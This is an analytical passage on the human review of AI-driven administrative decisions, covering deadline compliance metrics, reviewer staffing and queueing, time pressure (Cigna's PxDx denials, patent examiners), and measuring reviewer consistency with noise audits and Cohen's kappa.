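If the agency counts only closed cases, it finished 76 of 80 on time and can report 95% compliance. But 15 open requests have already missed the deadline, and nothing the reviewers do now can make them on time. Counting every request that is either closed or overdue gives 76 of 95, or 80%:

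compliance = closed on time ÷ (all closed + open and overdue)

Depending on how many of the five remaining requests reviewers finish on time, the final figure for the 100 requests will be between 76% and 81%, well below 95%.

Counting only closed cases also penalizes an agency for clearing its backlog. If reviewers finished all 15 overdue requests tomorrow, the reported figure would fall from 95% to 80%, even though 15 more people would have an answer. The agency could keep reporting 95% by leaving those requests unfinished. If it instead counts open overdue cases as late, the figure is 80% both before and after reviewers finish them.

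Percentiles calculated only from closed reviews have the same flaw. At least 90% of the closed reviews took 45 days or less, so their 90th percentile is within the limit. But 19 of the 100 requests have already gone past 45 days, so the 90th percentile for all requests must be above 45 days. Its exact value depends on how long the open cases take.

The 80% figure is still slightly too high, because a recent request counts as a success as soon as a reviewer finishes it, while an open request that arrived the same day doesn't count until it is overdue. Suppose 10 of the 76 successes came from requests that arrived less than 45 days ago. Leaving out those 10 and the five open requests that aren't yet due gives 66 of 85, or 78%.

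The cleanest method is to track all the review requests received in a given month. For January 2027, the agency would wait until 17 March, 45 days after the end of the month, and then count how many reviews it had finished on time. By then, every review will have met or missed its deadline. But managers wouldn't learn about a problem in early January until mid-March, so they also need a daily figure.

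For that they can use the age of the open cases. Suppose the agency's 20 open requests look like this:

| Days since the request | Open cases |
|---|---|
| 0–45 | 5 |
| 46–60 | 6 |
| 61–90 | 5 |
| Over 90 | 4 |

If the four oldest cases are still open next month, reviewers are probably avoiding them, and a manager can assign them in an afternoon. If the number in the 46–60 group keeps growing, the agency is taking in more work than it can finish and needs more reviewers or fewer reviews. A total of 15 overdue cases wouldn't show which problem the agency has.

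Regulators can make the same mistake. Colorado's August draft required a company to keep timestamps and other records "when a Meaningful Human Review is conducted". An inspector who asked only for those records would see the completed reviews but miss the requests the company ignored. The inspector would also need the log of incoming requests, which should record each request when it arrives, before anyone decides whether to do a review.

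### When the deadline passes

An agency has to decide what happens if a reviewer misses the deadline. The AI's output can stand, the person can win automatically, the case can move to someone else, or the decision can stay on hold.

Letting the output stand when a review is late is easiest for the organisation, but it gives the organisation little reason to hurry, and the person is harmed if the output was wrong. Colorado's August draft comes close to this for people who apply for something new, because it doesn't reverse a refusal when the review is late. If finishing the review late counts as fixing the violation, and the company has the usual 60 days to fix it, an applicant could wait 105 days before the company faced any penalty.

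Medicare Advantage uses a milder version of this option. If a plan misses the deadline for its first decision, the delay counts as a refusal. The patient still has no treatment but can appeal without waiting for a letter.

If a missed deadline automatically decides the case in the person's favour, the burden of delay moves to the organisation, which also controls how many reviewers it employs. Michigan's insurance law, for example, treats a non-urgent prior authorisation request as granted if the insurer doesn't act on it within seven days.

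Whether the benefits agency should grant overdue claims depends on how many of the refusals were wrong. Suppose 5 of the 15 overdue requests concern wrong refusals, and that a wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm while a wrongful payment does $500. If the refusals stand, the harm is 5 × $5,000 = $25,000. If the agency grants all 15 claims, 10 of them are wrongful payments, and the harm is 10 × $500 = $5,000. With these amounts, granting all the claims does less harm whenever more than 500/5,500, or about 9%, of the late refusals are wrong.

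The agency's AI gets 20 of its 300 daily refusals (6.7%) wrong, which is below that threshold. But people who ask for a review probably have better cases than the average person who was refused. The agency would need to check a sample of their claims to find out. It should also expect some people to submit weak requests when they hear the queue is long, and some reviewers to refuse claims on the last day to avoid an automatic grant. For a prescription or a gun licence, where a wrong approval could kill someone, automatic grants would usually be a bad rule.

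Escalation gives the case to someone who wasn't responsible for the delay. When a Medicare Advantage plan reconsiders its own refusal and misses the deadline, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. Under the Digital Services Act, users must take the case to a certified dispute body themselves. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. In both systems the person keeps waiting, so the second reviewer needs a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

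The last option is to put the decision on hold until the review is done. Colorado's draft required companies to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". It also required the notice of a cut to say when the cut would take effect, so someone about to lose an energy subsidy would know how soon to request a review. Under American food benefit rules, people who appeal a cut in time can usually keep their existing benefits until the hearing decision, whether or not the cut was automated, but they have to repay the difference if they lose.

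Suspending a decision protects people who already have something, such as a tenancy or a monthly payment. It doesn't help the cleaner, who applied for a new benefit and would still have no rent money if the refusal were put on hold. It also doesn't help a patient whose new prescription can't go ahead until a doctor approves it.

For new claims, the agency could instead make provisional payments from the day a review becomes overdue. If the benefit is $600 a month and 15 reviews each finish 30 days late, this costs up to $9,000, of which $3,000 goes to the five people who should have been receiving the benefit. The agency could try to recover the other $6,000, but people who have spent it on rent may be unable to repay it. Recovery would also make it riskier for the cleaner to accept the money, since nobody yet knows how the review will end.

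## How many reviewers does a deadline require?

An agency can meet a review deadline only if its reviewers have enough hours for the incoming cases. The benefits agency sends its 200 least certain claims to reviewers every day. At 15 minutes each, these take 50 hours. After meetings, training and breaks, a reviewer has about six hours a day for cases, so eight reviewers supply 48 hours, enough for 192 claims.

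The other eight claims each day join the backlog. After 50 working days, 400 claims are waiting, but because reviewers finish 192 a day, a new claim waits only about two working days. If the agency applied its 15-day target to these claims, the typical claim would not miss it until the shortage had lasted about a year.

| Reviewers at work | Hours a day | Utilisation | Daily change in backlog | Time to clear 400 claims |
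|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 104% | +8 | Never |
| 9 | 54 | 93% | −16 | 25 working days |
| 10 | 60 | 83% | −40 | 10 working days |

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming work takes up. The table counts only reviewers who are at work, so the agency has to employ more people than the table shows. If holidays and sickness take up 10% of working days, nine employees supply only 48.6 hours on average and the backlog grows again, so the agency needs ten.

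The estimate of 15 minutes matters just as much. At 17 minutes per claim, 200 claims take almost 57 hours, too many for nine reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes each AI flag takes 5 minutes to check. Halving or doubling that time halves or doubles the cost of a system that relies on these checks alone. The simulation assumes reviewers correct the same errors either way, which is doubtful if checks are shorter because staff are rushed.

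### From backlog to waiting time

Little's law, named after the researcher John Little, connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it:

cases waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If 200 claims arrive each day and each waits three days, the queue holds the last three days' arrivals, or 600 claims. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for long-run averages, however irregular the arrivals and whatever order reviewers work in, as long as the backlog isn't steadily growing or shrinking.

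Managers can use it to turn a waiting-time target into a limit on the queue. To keep the average wait to five working days, the agency must keep the queue to about 1,000 claims. Managers can easily count the queue every morning, but they can't know a claim's full waiting time until the wait is over.

An outsider can also use the law to check published figures. If the agency reports an average wait of five days but has had about 3,000 claims waiting all year, with 200 arriving a day, the real average is about 15 days. The agency may have started timing claims after they arrived, or left out claims that are still open. The law gives only the average wait, so it can't show how many claims missed their deadline.

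### Why waits climb near full utilisation

Nine reviewers have four spare hours a day between them. That may not be enough to meet the deadline, because claims don't arrive evenly and a reviewer who has nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon.

The simplest model has one reviewer, claims that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly in a way that makes a half-finished review take, on average, as long again as a new one. Let L be the average number of claims waiting or under review. A new claim waits for L reviews and then has its own, so it spends L + 1 review times in the office. By Little's law, L equals the arrival rate multiplied by that total time. The arrival rate multiplied by one review time is the utilisation, ρ, so:

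L = ρ(L + 1), and therefore L = ρ/(1 − ρ)

Because a new claim waits for L reviews, this is also the average wait, measured in review times.

| Utilisation | Average wait in review times | Wait if a review takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 24 hours 45 minutes |

The waits are in working hours, so the last one is about four six-hour days. Going from 80% to 95% busy gives the reviewer 19% more work but makes claimants wait nearly five times as long, because the reviewer's spare time falls from 20% to 5%. The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly 15 minutes, and longer if very short reviews were mixed with very long ones.

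A wait of a few hours won't cause a missed 45-day deadline, but a surge that lasts several days can cause more serious delays. If a change in the benefit rules brings 300 claims a day for a week, nine reviewers will have 420 extra claims at the end of the week and need another 26 working days to clear them. Ten reviewers will have 300 and clear them in seven and a half days. Cutting the tenth post would raise utilisation in ordinary weeks, but the agency would recover much more slowly from the next surge.

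### Shared queues and urgent claims

The agency can shorten waits without hiring anyone by having its nine reviewers share one queue. If each reviewer had a separate queue and was busy 93% of the time, the average wait under the one-reviewer model would be just over three hours. With a shared queue and the same assumptions, it would be about 17 minutes. Separate queues are slower because one reviewer can be idle while a colleague has six claims waiting.

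Pooling works this well only if every reviewer can handle every claim. An agency with specialists in areas such as foreign tax records could let them take general claims when their own queue is empty. Reviewers should also take the next claim in line, because difficult claims may stay in the pool if reviewers can choose.

Giving urgent claims priority changes who waits but doesn't add reviewer hours. At the agency with eight reviewers and 400 claims waiting, everyone waits about two days. If 20 of each day's 200 claims are urgent and go first, reviewers can decide them the same day. That leaves capacity for 172 of the others, whose wait rises to about 2.3 days. This is worthwhile if the urgent claimants face eviction. If half of all claimants got priority, the rest would wait more than four days, and the continuing shortage would fall entirely on them.

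Taking the shortest reviews first would reduce the average wait. But claims that need a phone call to a former employer, such as the hotel cleaner's, would go to the back of the queue.

### What gives when staff are too few

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, states that the number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, must not exceed the reviewer time available. If it does, some outputs get no review or each gets a less thorough one. An agency can also let the backlog grow, at least until claims start to miss their deadlines.

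A growing backlog is easy to see, and a drop in the number of claims reviewed can show up in a log. Shorter reviews are harder to notice because every claim still gets a review on time. Eight reviewers could review all 200 claims by spending 14.4 minutes on each, which would probably do little harm. Six reviewers would have to cut that to 10.8 minutes.

Those six could instead review 144 claims for the full 15 minutes each. The 200 claims contain 35 errors. If these are spread evenly, reviewers who catch 60% of them would correct about 15 in the 144 claims. If they hurried through all 200, they would have to catch more than 43% to correct as many. If the agency left out the claims least likely to be wrong, hurried reviewers would need an even higher catch rate to match the slower review. So reviewing fewer claims properly is often better, but it isn't an option where the law requires a person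 to decide every case, as at Canada's Level III.

Hurried review can also make the AI look better than it is. If reviewers catch 60% of the 35 errors, they correct 21. If they catch 40%, they correct 14, and a manager who sees fewer overrides might cut the review team again, believing that the AI has improved. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors accumulate.

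### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve a patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and each promotion cuts their allotted time by roughly 10 to 15%. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest.

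Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. They compared the same examiners at different grades, so the result doesn't depend on lenient examiners being promoted more often. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Examiners also spend different numbers of years at each grade, which helps separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

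As examiners' time fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis accounted for experience. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners' grant rates jumped when they were promoted and eventually fell among those who stayed at the same grade, which fits the idea that they learned to work within the new limit.

After promotions, examiners also did less of the slowest work. A smaller share of their rejections were for obviousness, which usually requires combining several earlier documents. They also found a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications listed on the patents they granted. Patent owners were about 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it while at the top grade rather than the lowest, which suggests that the extra patents were worth less.

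The study doesn't directly measure how many patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. Lack of time is a more convincing explanation for the higher grant rates than carelessness under lighter supervision. Promotions to the top grades do bring less supervision, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal level of supervision stayed the same, and the biggest drop was in the rejections that take longest. Supervisors may still have informally checked less.

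Hurried examiners granted more patents because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it. At the benefits agency, a hurried reviewer would probably accept the AI's output, whether it was a grant or a refusal. If the software proposes only refusals, hurried reviewers will mostly issue refusals.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a medical bill against a list of diagnoses for which it would cover the test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

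Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At one minute each, it would take 5,000 hours, or about 21 doctors working six hours a day for two months. At 15 minutes each, Cigna would need more than 300 doctors on the same schedule. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that having doctors review each denial would be an "administrative hassle". An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small bills.

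Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software and not AI, that it covered about 50 low-cost procedures, and that doctors used it only after patients had received care. The company said most patients paid nothing extra after a denial. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that doctors could resubmit denied claims with a corrected diagnosis code.

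The 1.2-second average covers only denied claims, so the 94% doesn't show how much attention those claims got. But the average doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the codes and the coverage policy were right, longer reviews might have changed few results. At least one denial was wrong, though. An independent reviewer found that a $350 vitamin D test had been medically necessary, seven months after the patient had it and after Cigna had rejected a first appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica saw, so appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes.

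Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the denied benefits. He also dropped three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna had evidence that PxDx had not caused their denials, but he let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duty to members and violated California's unfair competition law. The health plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", but the judge found that reading contrary to the plan's plain language, according to Courthouse News.

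That ruling concerned whether the case could continue, and no court has yet decided how long the doctors spent. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, so two remain, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives the trial date as 30 November 2027.

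### Experiments with time pressure

An experiment can separate the effect of time from the effects of promotions or company policy. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had a time limit for half of the images in each session.

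In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after the AI gave one. An estimate counted as right if it put the image on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test needs. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short. An expert who estimates 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40% will end at 30% if they weigh the two equally. This moves the sample across the 25% line, even though the expert hasn't copied the AI.

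But the AI improved accuracy overall and reduced the harm that time pressure did to unaided estimates. A hurried expert with a good AI may do better than a hurried expert alone, but be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in switches. Everyone also used the AI in the second session, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

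When reviewers see the AI's recommendation also matters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people short of time were less likely to depart from the recommendation if they saw it first, and less likely to change their own decision if they had made it beforehand. Asking reviewers for their own view first could protect them from a wrong output but also make them slower to accept a right one. In another experiment, showing the recommendation first saved time with similar accuracy, so short-staffed agencies will be tempted to do that.

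Giving reviewers more time may also lead them to overturn more correct decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more wrong AI advice but also more correct advice. At the benefits agency, the same pattern would raise both the catch rate and the false overturn rate. However, the experiment didn't assign people different amounts of time, and some may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice.

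*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee AI agents. Participants under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. They also adjusted their checking based on the stakes, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly.

### Adding a minimum to the deadline

If managers measure only speed, reviewers have a reason to shorten the parts of a review that nobody measures. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Debby Day, a medical director there, said managers warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). Day said the way to hit the numbers was to "deny, deny, deny". Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

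An agency that sets a maximum wait should also set a minimum average review time per case, or measure the quality of reviews. Managers can work out the average from the staff rota and the number of closed cases.

The minimum review time should be a weekly average rather than a requirement for each claim, because a reviewer might need two minutes for a duplicate application and 40 for the cleaner's. An average lets reviewers move time from easy claims to hard ones. The agency could choose the figure by giving reviewers cases seeded with known errors and varying the time allowed. If reviewers caught 45% of the errors in 8 minutes, 60% in 15 and 62% in 25, then 15 minutes would be a reasonable minimum.

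Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it well. The model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that a reviewer who overestimates the AI will check less and let more errors through. That reviewer will look efficient on a speed chart and could meet a minimum review time by leaving files open. A quality measure, such as the catch rate on seeded cases, would expose the problem.

The agency can then work out its staffing from the minimum. At 15 minutes a claim, it needs nine reviewers at work and ten on the payroll. If it can afford only eight, it should lengthen the deadline or review fewer claims where the law allows, and tell the public which it has chosen.

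## How consistent are reviewers, and what makes them more so?

Two reviewers could each spend 15 minutes on the hotel cleaner's claim and reach different answers. One might phone the former employer and grant the claim, while the other trusts the tax record and upholds the refusal. Whether the cleaner can pay the rent then depends on which reviewer was free when the file came up. Psychologists call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise".

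Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "noise" in a 2021 book. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book, describes the three types they distinguish. Level noise means that some people are stricter overall than others. Pattern noise means that people respond differently to particular cases, for instance because they weigh the same facts differently. Occasion noise means that one person judges the same case differently on different days.

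| Type | Example at the benefits agency | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | One reviewer overturns 20% of refusals and a colleague overturns 5% | Compare their rates on randomly assigned claims |
| Pattern noise | Both overturn 10%, but one gives more weight to payslips and the other to letters from employers | Give both the same claims |
| Occasion noise | A reviewer refuses a claim on Friday that they would have granted on Monday | Give the reviewer the same claim weeks later with the names changed |

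An agency's ordinary statistics can show only level noise, which here means differences in how often reviewers overturn refusals. If two reviewers each overturn 10 of the same 100 refusals, they may have chosen the same 10 claims or 20 different ones.

### The insurance audit

Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman describing an experiment at an insurance company that he said started his interest in noise. About 50 specialists read the same realistic case, in which a financial firm wanted insurance against fraud, and each put a dollar value on it. The researchers then took pairs of specialists and divided the difference between their two figures by the average.

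In the insurance audit that strategy+business describes, the median difference was 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for claims adjusters, who set payouts. For example, premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55% of their average. In the book's survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, the median estimate of how much variation to expect was 10%.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe running audits of this kind at two financial services firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four of them. Everyone took part on the same day so nobody could pass on the details, and the organisers didn't say they were studying consistency. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average was 48% at the first firm, where about 70 people took part, and 60% at the second,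 where about 50 did.

People with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else. Kahneman and colleagues think this is because most professionals rarely get quick, clear feedback, so experience makes them more confident without bringing their judgements closer together.

These audits used only ten cases in total, and the participants chose an amount, whereas a benefits reviewer mostly chooses between yes and no. So the 55% figure doesn't mean reviewers would disagree about 55% of claims. But the method is easy to copy, because nobody needs to know the right answers. If the agency gave the same 20 old claims to all nine reviewers, the audit would take 45 hours, a little less than one day of the team's time.

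The same person can also be inconsistent. Kahneman and colleagues cite research in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations as their day went on, but more after visiting a place with serious problems. A benefits reviewer who has just uncovered a fraud might be harder on the next claimant.

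### Asylum judges in the same building

*Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared officials who handled similar cases. Clerks often assigned the cases at random, so large differences in grant rates were unlikely to come from differences among the applicants. In Miami, one immigration judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%.

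If those two judges had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them, even if the more lenient judge had granted every case the stricter one granted. Similar grant rates would not have shown that they agreed, because two judges who each grant 50% of cases could disagree about every case.

*Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*, a chart based on the study by Pickens (2019), shows that female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations granted asylum more often, and those who had worked for the immigration service did so less often. Applicants with a lawyer also did better, which isn't necessarily noise, because lawyers may take stronger cases or present them better. These figures don't show which judges were right.

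### Bail judges and risk scores

The economist Alex Albright studied what happened when Kentucky added recommendations to the algorithmic risk predictions available to judges who set bail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. Recommending lenient bail increased its use by 50%.

Albright's explanation is that judges face milder consequences for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the system had recommended release. A benefits reviewer who follows the AI may get the same protection, so a team's decisions can become more uniform without anyone finding the AI's reasoning more convincing.

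Judges still chose when to depart from the recommendation, and they rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Judges see facts that the score leaves out, so defendants with the same score may still differ, but an agency should investigate a disparity like this before attributing it to careful individual judgement.

RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also found large differences between judges. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from the tool's recommendations, they often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

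### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. But two reviewers who uphold nearly everything will agree on most cases even if they choose their few overturns at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose reviewers A and B both examine the same 100 AI outputs.

| | B upholds | B overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
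| A upholds | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A overturns | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 84 cases. If each upheld 88% of cases at random, both would uphold 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% and both would overturn 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. Chance alone would therefore produce 79% agreement, which leaves 21 percentage points of possible improvement. The reviewers achieved about 5 of those points:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79) = 0.24

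A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

| Reviewers' decisions | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each overturns 50% | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Each overturns 12% | 84% | 79% | 0.24 |
| One overturns 12%, the other overturns nothing | 88% | 88% | 0 |

Kappa falls when one answer dominates because chance agreement rises, leaving less room for agreement beyond chance. The last row shows why correcting for chance is useful. A reviewer who approves every file without reading it agrees with a colleague more often than A and B agree with each other, but the kappa for that pair is zero.

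The low kappa for A and B reflects a real problem. B overturned only 4 of the 12 outputs that A overturned, so a claimant who wins before A has a one in three chance of winning before B. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from the AI conference NeurIPS. In 2014 and 2021, two committees separately reviewed the same submissions, about 10% of the total, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers that the other had accepted.

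But when overturns are rare, a few cases can change kappa a lot. If A and B had agreed on 88 cases instead of 84, with the same overturn rates, kappa would have been 0.43. In their own study, Kim and colleagues had scientists rate criticisms of research papers. Raters agreed 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was 0.12. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates, was 0.81. An agency that published only one of these numbers could make the same reviewers look almost random or highly consistent, so it should publish the full table of decisions.

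Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers who judge the same cases. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible, because it allows any number of reviewers and lets each of them skip some cases. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For A and B, alpha is 0.25, almost the same as kappa, and like kappa it falls when one answer dominates. Its other advantage is that it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. If reviewers set the amount of a payment, $600 versus $590 can count as a small disagreement and $600 versus nothing as a large one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used alpha to compare 15 people who labelled the same quotations, and found low to medium agreement.

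### Reviewers of AI reports and online posts

People who check AI outputs also disagree a good deal. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, asked nine radiologists to correct chest X-ray reports, some written by an AI and some by other radiologists. Three reviewers checked each case without knowing which reports were the AI's. More than 80% of the errors and omissions they flagged were flagged by only one of the three. Trainees tended to rate more errors as clinically significant than their seniors did, which is a form of level noise.

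The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every case in which someone had flagged a critical error. The share of reports with such an error fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for the AI and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the radiologists. This review could only lower the figures, because it skipped the cases that nobody had flagged. The drop suggests that some of the flags were false alarms, but many of the critical errors that the seniors confirmed may have been noticed by only one reviewer.

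In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI tool for clinics, two physicians independently rated the care in 1,387 cases. They agreed on 66% to 78% of ratings, depending on whether they were judging the patient history, tests, diagnosis or treatment. For errors in these four areas, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29.

Content moderators often disagree too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one in seven cases. Many of these cases depended on the user's intent, as with trolling. Logs can't show disagreement when only one moderator looks at a post, so the rate might be higher if two people judged every post.

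In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two authors judged cases in which AI models had made different moderation decisions. The kappa for their agreement was 0.27. These cases were unusually hard, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary moderation. Kappas from different tasks also aren't directly comparable, because they depend partly on the share of overturns or removals.

### Written criteria and separate scores

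Written criteria can make reviewers more consistent by giving them the same question to answer. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had people judge Arabic Facebook posts about the Palestine–Israel conflict. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion about what Facebook should remove. Even with the written standards, they disagreed about many posts.

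Criminal sentencing provides evidence from real decisions. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. In 1984 Congress passed a law that led to mandatory sentencing ranges for federal judges, and variation between judges dropped significantly. After the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business. Other things also changed over those two decades, but coincidence is less likely because variation moved in the expected direction both times.

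Criteria still leave room for interpretation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two AI models applied the same policy to the same post. One labelled it intolerant because it attacked Christian beliefs, while the other labelled it rude because of its crude language. Two people could easily disagree in the same way, and a longer policy might just give them more passages to choose from.

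Another remedy is to have reviewers score separate factors before they make an overall decision. At the agency, a reviewer could first record whether the income figure is current, whether the documents are genuine and whether the household meets the other conditions. Separate scores make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists who assessed stained tissue agreed more on the stain's location (kappa 0.70) than on its intensity (0.58), so a trainer could concentrate on intensity.

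More evidence supports combining factors with a formula than having people score them. Kahneman and colleagues recommend choosing six to eight relevant factors and weighting them equally, which they say is often about as accurate as a statistical model. A formula gives the same result for the same inputs, but someone has to supply them, and in the cleaner's case the reviewers disagree about the income figure.

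### The food inspectors' trial

The best evidence on calibration meetings, in which reviewers compare their judgements of the same cases, comes from food inspectors in King County, Washington. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. These inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. Both scored the same restaurant separately and then discussed their differences. At weekly meetings, the group worked through the rules that had caused the most confusion.

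Inspectors disagreed in about 60% of these joint visits, but their rate of disagreement on any single item could be much lower. If an inspection covered ten major items and inspectors disagreed about each one 9% of the time, they would differ on at least one item in 61% of visits.

Ho also analysed more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to find 17% to 19% more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so differences between inspectors shrank. The trial is unusually useful because it measured the effect on everyday work as well as on the exercises.

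The inspectors got joint visits, meetings, training and new written guidance together, so the trial can't show which of these worked. It also didn't establish that all the additional citations were correct. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) also reports that substantial differences between inspectors remained. The county nevertheless extended peer review to all its food inspectors, monthly or bimonthly.

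If nine reviewers at the benefits agency worked in pairs one day a week, they would lose about 10% of their capacity, enough to make the backlog grow again. The agency would need a tenth reviewer at work or less frequent sessions.

A less expensive option is to give feedback to outliers. If the agency assigns claims at random, it can tell reviewers how their overturn rates compare with their colleagues'. Ho notes that American judges who decide disability claims had grant rates from 4% to 98%, so some outliers are easy to spot. Smaller differences may be due to chance. A reviewer whose long-run overturn rate is 12% will overturn between 6 and 18 claims out of 100 about 95% of the time.

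The average overturn rate may also be wrong. A reviewer with a high rate may be the only one who phones employers, and pressing that reviewer to match the others would make decisions more consistent but less accurate. Discussing particular cases, as the food inspectors did, is safer than setting a target rate. *Refugee Roulette* similarly recommends better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas for asylum judges.

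### Two reviewers and a tie-breaker

In blind double review, two people decide a case without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles any disagreement. If the three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three would be right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two would be right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

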